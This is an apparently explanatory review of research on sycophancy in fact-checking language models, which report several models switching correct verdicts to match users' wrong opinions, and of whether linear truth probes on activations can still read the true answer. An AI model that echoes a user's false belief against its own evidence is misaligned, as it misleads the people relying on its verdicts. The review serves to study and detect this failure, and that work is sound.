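# Internal truth representations as a check on framing effects in fact verification

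## When a fact-checking model's verdict follows the user's opinion

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a claim is true. A large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word, can attempt this from memory, without searching or being given evidence. The verdict then depends only on the model and the wording of the request, which often includes the user's opinion. Researchers have shown many times that this opinion can change the verdict. One possible remedy is to ignore the verdict and apply a small classifier to the numbers the model computes before it answers. Such classifiers can often tell true claims from false ones. Researchers disagree about whether they still can when the user's opinion has changed the verdict, and a fact-checking tool built this way would work only if they can.

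The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false; the capital is Canberra. A user can ask about it neutrally ("Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?"), or add "I believe this is true" or "I believe this is false". A model that leans towards its user will answer "false", "true" and "false" respectively, even though the facts are the same and the user has given no reason for either opinion. The last verdict is correct, but a model that merely echoed the user would give it too, so it is weak evidence that the model assessed the claim. This example is illustrative, and a good current model may well answer correctly all three times. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that includes requests of this form, pairing "Is it true that p?" with "I believe that p. Is it true that p?".

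Framing is how a request presents a claim, and it can change while the claim stays the same. A stated opinion, a named speaker, an earlier conversation or a presupposition (something the wording takes for granted) can each frame a claim. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) illustrates presupposition with a claim about a Bollywood film that won the Oscar in 1928. A model may search for the film without checking whether there were Oscars that year, and the first were held in 1929. The paper also reports that accuracy varied by up to 6% between three prompts that asked for the same check, supplied the evidence and stated no opinion. Any rewording will therefore change the results somewhat, so a study of opinions has to show more than a change in results.

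A request can also be ambiguous about what the user wants checked. Fact verification concerns only whether a claim is true, but if someone says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", the right answer is yes even when X is false. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten models such questions and found them 28 points less accurate when X was false, largely because they checked whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. This error is the opposite of deference, since the model overrides the user.

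### Yielding and not knowing

If the model answers "true" after the user says Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have deferred to the user, or it may never have known the capital. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim and genuine agreement as echoing a true one. It applies these labels only to questions the model reliably gets right under a neutral prompt. The right answer must beat the alternatives by a large margin, the model must give other answers little probability, and the answer must stay the same across paraphrases and repeated sampling. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model still answers correctly after the options are swapped.

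The strictness matters because guessing gets about half of all yes/no questions right. A test that requires only one correct neutral answer counts those guesses as knowledge, even though a model that changes a guess isn't abandoning something it knew. Many published sycophancy rates are based on this weaker test.

### How far an opinion moves the verdict

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this effect in a fact-checking tool. The researchers gave Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite 12,165 yes/no questions derived from real search queries. They instructed each model to act as a fact-checking assistant, not to search the web, and to answer only "yes", "no" or "uncertain". They asked each question neutrally, then with "I think the answer is Yes. What do you think?", and then with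 "No" in place of "Yes". They tested every version with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives percentages of all replies, and the remainder were "uncertain".

| Model | Correct, neutral | Correct, user wrong | Correct, user right | Incorrect, neutral | Incorrect, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.3 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 20.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 61.3 | 56.1 | 71.0 | 29.3 | 41.4 |
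| DeepSeek | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 56.7 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 19.9 | 26.9 |
| Doubao | 44.3 | 42.1 | 52.7 | 12.5 | 21.6 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 62.8 | 63.0 | 73.1 | 21.1 | 31.1 |

When the user gave a wrong opinion, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 points, but incorrect replies rose in all six settings. For Doubao with reasoning, they rose by ten points while accuracy did not change. The model had sided with the user instead of answering "uncertain". Qwen with reasoning answered incorrectly on 56.1% of the questions it had previously called uncertain once the user backed the wrong answer. These are failures for anyone relying on the tool, but they are not sycophantic agreement in the strict sense, because the model had not given a correct answer to begin with.

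Outright reversals were rarer. DeepSeek without reasoning had the highest rate, with 12.1% of its correct answers turning wrong and another 18.4% turning uncertain. Those changes alone would have lowered its accuracy by almost 16 points, but it fell by only about four. So on roughly 12% of the questions, the model switched to the correct answer while the user was arguing for the incorrect one. With so many changes against the user's opinion, some of the changes towards it must also be noise.

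When the models answered without reasoning, a user's wrong opinion lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 9.2 points on questions whose answer is yes, and raised it by 4.5 to 9.9 points on questions whose answer is no. Users who said "I think the answer is Yes" therefore got the answer "No" more often than users who gave no opinion. Adding an opinion seems to have made these models more likely to answer "no" whatever the opinion was. A study that tested only one kind of question would have mistaken this effect for deference or resistance to the user.

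Telling the models to judge independently had mixed results. Qwen with reasoning gained 7.2 points of accuracy when the user's opinion was wrong, but Doubao without reasoning changed more of its correct answers to "uncertain".

Blunter pressure on smaller models changes verdicts much more often. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) let four open-weight models (models anyone can download) answer first, then replied "I think the answer is…", naming a wrong answer, and added "Are you sure?". On the fact-verification dataset EX-FEVER, this overturned 91.2% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 96.8% from Llama-3.2-3B, 96.4% from Gemma-3-4B and 35.9% from Qwen3-8B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models were initially right on only 60% to 66% of the claims, so many of the overturned answers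 were probably guesses, but guessing alone can hardly explain why three of the four models abandoned more than 90% of their correct answers.

Larger commercial models from 2026 also yield, at very different rates. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave hard multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. When the user suggested a different answer, Opus 5 switched to it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. In half of these cases the model had been wrong and the user right, so the figures mix harmful yielding with useful correction. Opus 5's low rate also suggests some stubbornness. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 switched only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. These rates include cases where switching would have corrected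 a mistake.

The same model can defer to users at very different rates in different studies. Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of these studies. Nguyen and Salim found that it still judged a plainly false statement correctly 83% of the time after a user professed to believe it. Shapira and colleagues tested it on science and common-sense questions that it had first answered correctly. It changed its answer 57.4% of the time when the user offered an unsupported suggestion or doubt, and 89.7% of the time when the user added an argument. On EX-FEVER, as noted, it gave up nine in ten of its correct answers. The studies used claims of different difficulty and different kinds of pressure. Phrasing also matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work by Dubois and colleagues in which the measured sycophancy changed substantially depending on whether the user's input was phrased as a question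 or an assertion. Training matters too. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), users' false beliefs raised error rates both in ordinary models and in models trained for warmth, but by 11 points more in the warm models.

### What there is to read inside the model

All of these figures describe what models answered. Looking behind the answer takes a little vocabulary.

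A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its vectors hold 4,096 numbers each. The vectors the model computes at each layer for each token are its activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues write the vector leaving a layer as the sum of the vector that entered, the output of an attention step, and the output of a small neural network that works on each token separately. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most attempts to read truth from a model use it.

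Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head copies some information from earlier tokens into the current one. This is how information from "I believe this is true" can reach the position where the model is about to produce its verdict. In models of this type, attention cannot use later tokens, so an opinion that follows the claim does not change the activations at the claim's own words. An opinion can change a reading of the activations only if it comes before the point where the reading is taken, either because the user stated it before the claim or because the reading is taken at the end of the prompt.

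The classifier that does the reading, a truth probe, gives each claim a score, and a higher score means the claim is more likely true. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true claim above a random false one. Suppose it gives two true claims scores of 3 and 1, and two false claims scores of 2 and 0. It ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false claims above true ones.

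AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so it can overstate how well a probe classifies statements in practice. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to detect sycophantic responses, rather than truth, and tested it on a form of pressure absent from its training data. Its AUROC was still 0.79, but its accuracy at the original cut-off was only 50.8%, about chance level.

### Retained, lost or inverted

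Suppose a truth probe works well on neutrally worded claims, scoring "Canberra is the capital of Australia" high and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" low. Now a user introduces each claim with a mistaken opinion about whether it is true, and the researcher applies the same probe without refitting it. Three things can happen to the ranking of the two claims.

The model's internal truth scores may still rank Canberra above Sydney as Australia's capital, even when its stated verdict agrees with a user who believes it is Sydney. A verifier could then report the internal reading instead of the stated verdict. A conflict between the two would also identify cases where the verdict had followed the user's opinion. The builder would still have to check the cut-off between scores counted as true and scores counted as false.

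When a prompt includes the user's opinion, the accuracy of a truth score read from the model's activations may fall to chance. No cut-off then separates the scores of true claims from those of false ones, and the verifier should decline to answer or go back to a neutral wording. A one-sentence opinion is easy to delete before asking again. Removing the opinion is harder when it runs through a long conversation or is presupposed by the claim itself, and those are the cases where reading activations would be worth the effort.

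The ranking may instead reverse, with the probe scoring Sydney above Canberra as Australia's capital. For a verifier, a reversed reading is worse than no reading, because the probe and the verdict would agree on the falsehood and a user would naturally take that agreement as independent confirmation. Flipping the score would not help, since the flip is right only when the user is wrong, and the verifier is supposed to find out whether the user is wrong.

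The choice of test claims can hide the difference between these outcomes. A probe that tracks only the user's opinion has an AUROC of 0 if every opinion in the test is misleading and 1 if every opinion is correct. If half the opinions are correct, for true and false claims alike, its AUROC is 0.5, and an inverted reading looks like a lost one. Researchers therefore need to report results for correct and misleading opinions separately.

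The reading should move with the verdict if the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and revises its estimate, and stay the same if the model keeps its estimate and merely goes along with the user. Behavioural evidence only weakly indicates which to expect. Shapira and colleagues told their four models either that the user would see the answer, or that only a private grader would see it and only factual correctness would count. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. This favours revision over politeness, but training could also produce a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer. Distinguishing the two requires access to activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

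## How a probe reads a truth value from activations

To build a truth probe, a researcher starts with claims already known to be true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write claims simple enough that the models had very likely learned whether they were true. The researcher runs each claim through the model and saves the activation vector of one token at one layer. The model doesn't have to output a verdict. Each vector is a list of several thousand numbers, which the researcher labels "true" or "false" to match the claim. The probe is a rule for predicting the label from the numbers.

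Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the end of a claim is the first place where a vector can reflect all of it. Marks and Tegmark tested which vectors matter with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They then reran the prompt, each time swapping in one vector from a run in which the city was Toronto, which makes the claim true. The swaps affected the answer in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the claim, and at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. The vectors at the name probably encode only which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. The truth value was therefore most likely to be found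 at the end of the claim, and the researchers read the activations at the full stop. Vectors at the word before it were less reliable because they sometimes clustered by that word, for example grouping all claims ending in "China".

They also used the patching results to choose a layer. Other researchers pick the layer where the gap between true and false claims is largest relative to the scatter within each group. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, computed this ratio for nine kinds of claim and found that the layer where it peaked varied by kind. A verifier that reads a single layer will therefore work better for some kinds of claim than for others.

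### Fitting, scoring and the cut-off

The most common rule is logistic regression. Poulis and colleagues average the training activations to get a vector μ, subtract it from each activation h, and compute

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, which gives the claim's score. The function σ turns the score into a probability p that the claim is true, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. The penalty is −log p for a true claim and −log(1 − p) for a false one, and fitting adjusts w to make the average penalty as small as possible. The fitted w is the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues fitted it on 70% of their claims and tested it on the other 30%.

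Difference of means needs no such search. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true claims and μ⁻ that of the false ones, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p = σ(θ · (h − μ)).

Suppose, for illustration, that activations had only two numbers and that a model produced the following four. Their average is (4, 3).

| Claim | Activation | Minus the average | Score, difference of means | Score, logistic regression |
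|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (7, 5) | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | (3, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (5, 5) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Lima is in France (false) | (1, 1) | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true claims average (5, 3) and the false ones (3, 3), so θ is (2, 0). "Paris is in France" scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 6, which σ converts to a probability of 0.998. With the cut-off at a score of 0, this probe gets only two of the four claims right, and its AUROC is 0.75. It does poorly because a claim about Paris differs from one about Lima by (4, 4), which is much larger than the (2, 0) that separates true from false. Logistic regression, run for long enough with no penalty on large weights, approaches the direction (1, −1). The city doesn't affect the score along that direction, since 4 × 1 − 4 × 1 = 0, and the probe gets all four claims right.

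Marks and Tegmark still saw an advantage in difference of means, because its direction θ matches how activations change between false and true claims. Adding (2, 0) to "Paris is in Peru" gives (7, 5), the activation of "Paris is in France". Adding (1, −1), which raises a false claim's logistic score to that of a true one, gives (6, 4), which matches no claim. They tested this on real models by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means the model's answer did not move, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. With probes fitted on city claims, difference of means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70B model the two were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

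These effects are weaker evidence about truth than they look, because a direction can change the model's answer without being a truth direction. A difference-of-means direction fitted on likely and unlikely nonfactual text scored 0.70 in the 13B model, even though it separated true from false statements poorly.

Marks and Tegmark also corrected the difference-of-means score for scatter, using θ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ), where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary within the true group and within the false group. If the four activations above had a little extra scatter in every direction, this correction would change θ to almost (1, −1). They applied it only when the test and training claims came from the same dataset, since the activations for other claims may scatter differently.

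The same four claims show how a frozen probe, fitted under one framing and applied unchanged under another, can give wrong readings. Suppose the new framing adds 3 to the second number of every activation. The logistic scores become −2 for the true claims and −4 for the false ones. The true claims still rank above the false ones, but the probe now calls all four false. If the framing instead adds 3 for true claims and subtracts 3 for false ones, the true claims score −2 and the false ones 2, so the probe's readings are inverted. In both cases, the first number, which holds the truth value in this made-up model, is unchanged, and the difference-of-means scores stay the same. A frozen probe can therefore give inverted readings while the truth value remains intact elsewhere in the activations.

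### Negation and the search for a general direction

Contrast-consistent search, one of the earliest truth probes, uses no labels. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced it in a paper presented in 2023. Marks and Tegmark describe the method as taking pairs of statements with opposite truth values and finding a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart.

Azaria and Mitchell, also in 2023, trained a small neural network on labeled statements instead of using a single direction. The network read the last token of each statement, and they always tested it on a topic absent from its training data. At layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, it classified about 83% of statements correctly on average. A model asked directly whether each statement was true was right about 56% of the time. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues later reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results in *Are the Hidden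 States Hiding Something?* (2025).

Levinstein and Herrmann then found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Adding "not" reverses a claim's truth value but keeps its other words, so the classifiers had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative claims, rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it could be how closely the things in a claim are associated. Paris and France are as closely associated in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France". It could also be the probability of the text. LLaMA-2-70B tended to give true city claims higher probability than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), but it tended to do the opposite for negated city claims (−0.63).

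Marks and Tegmark's probes were linear and transferred well in larger models. Probes fitted on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on claims about Spanish vocabulary in the 13B and 70B models. Fitting on claims together with their opposites generally improved transfer, which is consistent with features that accompany truth in one set and falsehood in the other cancelling out. Probes fitted to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood diverge, so likelihood alone cannot explain the results.

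Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are at work. A general direction, G, separates true from false whatever the wording. A second direction, P, depends on polarity, meaning whether the claim is affirmative or negated, and it separates negated claims the opposite way round from affirmative ones. Measured from the centre of its own group, a true affirmative claim then lies at G + P and a true negated claim at G − P. A difference-of-means probe fitted only on affirmative claims points along G + P. If G and P are perpendicular, its score for a true negated claim is proportional to

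(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

The probe classifies negated claims correctly if G is longer than P, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and labels true ones false and false ones true if P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues' remedy is to fit the probe on both affirmative and negated claims. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe the procedure in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, it finds one direction that best predicts the truth labels of both kinds of claim and another that separates the two kinds. It then reduces each activation to its position along these directions and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. The conference abstract by Bürger and colleagues reports 95% accuracy on simple statements and 82% on more complex lies, but Bürger's online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 95% for realistic lies, against 79% for ordinary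 logistic regression. In a reply to a reader of that summary, Bürger concedes that the general truth direction might still be a combination of narrower features, which could stop varying together on other kinds of text.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason why a program trained to predict words would separate true from false. Statements tend to appear alongside others with the same truth value, so telling true from false helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on text with this pattern first memorised individual facts, and only much later came to separate true from false along a line. The researchers found that the same pattern of co-occurrence plays a role in pretrained language models, though the full account of how the separation forms comes from the one-layer model.

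### How depth, task and instructions change the direction

Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their reported results come from Llama-3.1-8B. Their simplest claims were affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Harder claims added "not", joined two facts with "and", or stated how many cities on a list were in a given country. A separate set contained arithmetic with one, two or three operations, where the false answers were wrong by at most ten.

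Probes fitted on the simple affirmative claims were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated claims, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they almost always scored false claims as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, they ranked negated claims correctly too. A probe at layer 7 would therefore have looked excellent if tested only on affirmative claims.

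The strength of the two directions changes with depth as the formula above would suggest. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues took their measurements, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent one, which was declining. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition partway through the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. Their probes used logistic regression, so the formula fits them only roughly, but it accounts for both the inversion and the recovery.

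Probes could read truth only at later layers when the model had to work something out. For a single arithmetic operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, AUROC was still only about 0.65 at layer 12. Claims that required counting across a list of three or more cities also became readable late, and their AUROC levelled off at about 0.8. Probes were nearly perfect on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city separately instead of counting.

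A probe fitted on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one fitted on five-city lists scored 0.82. The harder claims therefore carried some truth signal, but the probe fitted on easier claims mostly missed it. A probe fitted on two-operation arithmetic also scored below 0.65 on three operations. The harder claims were longer, so length may have contributed to the poor transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) suggests how probes can transfer widely and still fail in particular cases. In its account, a model has many truth directions, ranging from general to specific, and a probe fitted on one kind of claim picks up a mixture of them.

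Poulis and colleagues also compared bare claims with claims placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions with and without this prompt were almost perpendicular. Probes fitted on bare claims did much worse on prompted claims at some layers for simple facts, and consistently worse for counting. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions.

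An instruction to judge correctness also helped some probes transfer. A probe fitted on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts when the claims were bare, but with the instruction its average AUROC on them reached 0.96. Its average on single operations rose from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the gains came mainly from probes fitted on counting. The instruction did not help with the hardest claims, and for some tasks it delayed the point at which truth became readable or lowered the best score.

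In control experiments, changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" brought the direction back close to that for bare claims, so the opening question was not enough by itself to turn it. Beginning the prompt with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright" also turned the direction, though by less, and did not improve transfer. Even words that have no bearing on the claim can therefore move the truth direction. If a frozen probe fails after "I believe this is true", a researcher can blame the opinion only after comparing the result with that for an irrelevant sentence in the same position. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' verdicts, so their experiments do not show whether the probe's reading and the model's verdict move together.

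### Reading a claim and grading an answer

All these probes score whether a claim that the model reads is true. Other probes score whether an answer that the model gives is correct, so the two kinds of score can differ even when both are right. For example, if the model judges the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" to be false, a claim probe should score low because the claim is false, and an answer probe should score high because the verdict is correct. If the model instead agrees with a mistaken user that the claim is true, both should score low. A fact verifier has to determine whether the claim is true, and a high score from an answer probe helps with that only if the model's answer is also known.

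Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models encode more facts than they express. They asked three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then fed each question and answer back into the model together, and a linear probe scored the activations. A question with its answer amounts to a claim, so this set-up is close to fact verification. They measured knowledge by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

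By this measure, the probe beat every method based on the models' outputs, including asking the model whether an answer was true and taking the probability of "True". Its average relative advantage over the best of these methods was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

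One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma was most likely to answer "BMW", with a probability of about 76%. When asked to judge the candidate answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being true, 0.98. The probe correctly ranked "Volvo Buses" first, scoring it 0.465 and "BMW Group" 0.065, but a verifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would still have rejected the correct answer.

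The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the output-based methods had none. Choosing among the 1,000 sampled answers by probe score also raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. The experiment shows that activations can encode facts missing from the answers, but it doesn't test whether they still do when a user presses an opinion on the model.

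Servedio and colleagues got much weaker results from text that models had written. They first replaced Azaria and Mitchell's false statements with more plausible ones, to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true statements. Average accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7B fell from 83% to between 74% and 77%, depending on the training data. Then they had Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B answer trivia questions, and trained and tested the classifiers on the answers. Average accuracy was about 56% to 59% across the layers they tried, and adjusting the cut-off did not help much.

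Servedio and colleagues' choice of questions explains part of this. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right about half the time, whereas Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer. Servedio and colleagues' figures therefore describe the cases where the model's knowledge is shakiest, and in two rather old models. A verifier will meet such cases too, and a probe's success on the locations of cities is weak evidence that it will handle them well.

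### What the wording alone gives away

A probe can score well even if the model has not computed whether a claim is true, because the claim's wording may predict its label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this risk for Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the claims, without a language model. These classifiers did no better than chance on city claims, but reached 99% accuracy on "larger than" claims and 97% on "smaller than" claims, since a claim that starts with a very large number and continues "is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on one of those two comparison sets could therefore score almost perfectly from the wording alone.

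Transfer between datasets is a harder test because clues in the wording of one dataset seldom carry over to another. The table compares the accuracy of text-only classifiers with that of the published difference-of-means probes.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City claims, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
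| Affirmative city claims | Negated city claims | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg divides a probe's gain over the text-only score by the largest gain possible. For the transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94, so almost none of that result can come from simple clues in the wording. The last two rows are less reassuring, because a clue learned from "larger than" gives the wrong answer on "smaller than", and the 13B probe was wrong almost as often as the text-only classifier. A more capable text-only classifier might also raise the baseline in the first two rows.

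If most user opinions in a training set are correct, the words "I believe this is true" also predict the label by themselves, and a probe can learn to rely on them instead of the claim. A text-only classifier trained on the same prompts, including the opinions, would show how much of the probe's score those words could explain.

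## Where in the network a stated opinion takes effect

A truth probe reads one token's vector at one layer, so a user's opinion can affect the probe's output only if information about it has reached that token by that layer. Researchers have traced how this information moves through the network mainly with the logit lens and activation patching. Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B, and nearly all concern multiple-choice questions rather than single claims.

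### Two ways to examine a layer

To choose its next word, a model takes the last token's vector from the final layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there. For the vector h at layer l, the probabilities are

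p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h)),

where Norm is the rescaling and W is the matrix. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose a middle layer gives option B a logit of 2 and options A, C and D logits of 0. Among the four, B then has a probability of e² / (e² + 3), or about 0.71. Repeating this at every layer shows where a preference for an answer appears.

The lens can decode only information that a vector holds in the format used by the final step. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, its output is hard to interpret, because a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. If the lens shows no preference at layer 12, the vector may still hold information that will decide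 the answer.

Activation patching can test for such information. Here the researcher copies the last token's vector at one layer from the neutral run into the run with the opinion, and lets the later layers continue from there. If the correct answer returns, the vector it replaced carried something the wrong answer depended on. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen and colleagues measure the effect with Δ, the logit of the neutral answer minus the logit of the user's answer. The share of the shift that a patch undoes is

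(Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ neutral − Δ opinion).

If Δ is 4 with the neutral prompt, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the opinion lowered Δ by 6 and the patch restored 3, undoing half of the opinion's effect.

### Does the correct answer come first?

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave an early version of the idea that a model reaches the right answer and then overrides it in later layers. They showed models examples with wrong labels, then a new item to label. Answers decoded from early and middle layers were about as accurate as when the examples were labelled correctly. Past a certain layer, the wrong labels lowered accuracy, and the researchers traced part of the drop to late attention heads that copy the false labels. If a user's opinion worked the same way, a verifier could decode the model's answer just before that layer.

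Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for such a layer when a user states an opinion. They gave seven models of similar size four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user wrote something like "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing, and individual rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions a model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate sycophantic agreement in the strict sense.

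Whether users introduced themselves as beginners or experts made little difference, with agreement varying by less than 5 points in six of the seven models. The exception was Pythia-6.9B, which agreed with beginners 51% of the time and with experts 58%. Wording the same opinion in the third person ("They believe...") had a larger effect, lowering agreement by 13.6 points on average. With this wording, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with beginners 24% of the time and with experts 35%. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap, though not all seven models did. These results suggest that some models do respond to authority, contrary to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models ignore it.

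Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a much stronger effect of authority on medical questions. After the options, they added a hint attributing a wrong answer to a medical student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. On questions Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly without a hint, its accuracy fell to 15% when the hint came from the physician but barely changed when it came from a first-year student. Joswin and colleagues point out that their experts held recognised positions in the field of the question, whereas Wang and colleagues paired expertise with subjects at random. They also suspect that models discount experts who vouch for themselves, which fits the third-person figures above.

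To find where the opinion takes over, Wang and colleagues computed a Decision Score at each layer. The logit lens gives the four options logits l(A) to l(D), and the score of option x is

DS(x) = (l(x) − min) / (max − min + ε),

where min and max are the smallest and largest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With logits of 1, 5, 2 and 4 for A to D, option D scores (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. The leading option always scores 1 and the weakest 0, so the score shows the order of preference but not its strength.

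In Llama-3.1-8B, neither prompt produced a clear preference in the first ten layers. The two runs separated between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer dominated whenever the prompt contained an opinion. The correct answer gained its lead over roughly the same layers in the neutral run, but never gained a strong lead in the opinion run. Wang and colleagues call the process an override of learned knowledge, but the lens shows no stage at which the model settles on the correct answer and then drops it. Their curves look more like a preference for the correct answer never formed.

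This fits poorly with the idea that the model computes the truth first and overrides it later. But it does not settle the question for truth probes, because the Decision Score tracks only the letters A to D, and a model could represent each option as true or false in a form that the final step cannot decode.

Wang and colleagues also compared the lens's full probability distributions for the two prompts using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence stayed negligible through the middle layers, then rose sharply to a peak near layer 23. They infer two stages, a shift in the preferred answer followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. But both measurements come from the logit lens, so neither could have detected an earlier change in a format the lens doesn't read. The paper is also inconsistent about the peak,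 which it places at layer 32 in the patching experiments.

Those experiments replaced vectors at layer 32, the last one. Patching vectors from the neutral run into the opinion run cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement in the neutral run to 47%. These results are weak evidence of where the opinion first takes effect. Everything the model has computed for its answer passes through the last layer, so a patch there can change the answer wherever the effect began.

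### The opinion arrives before the answer

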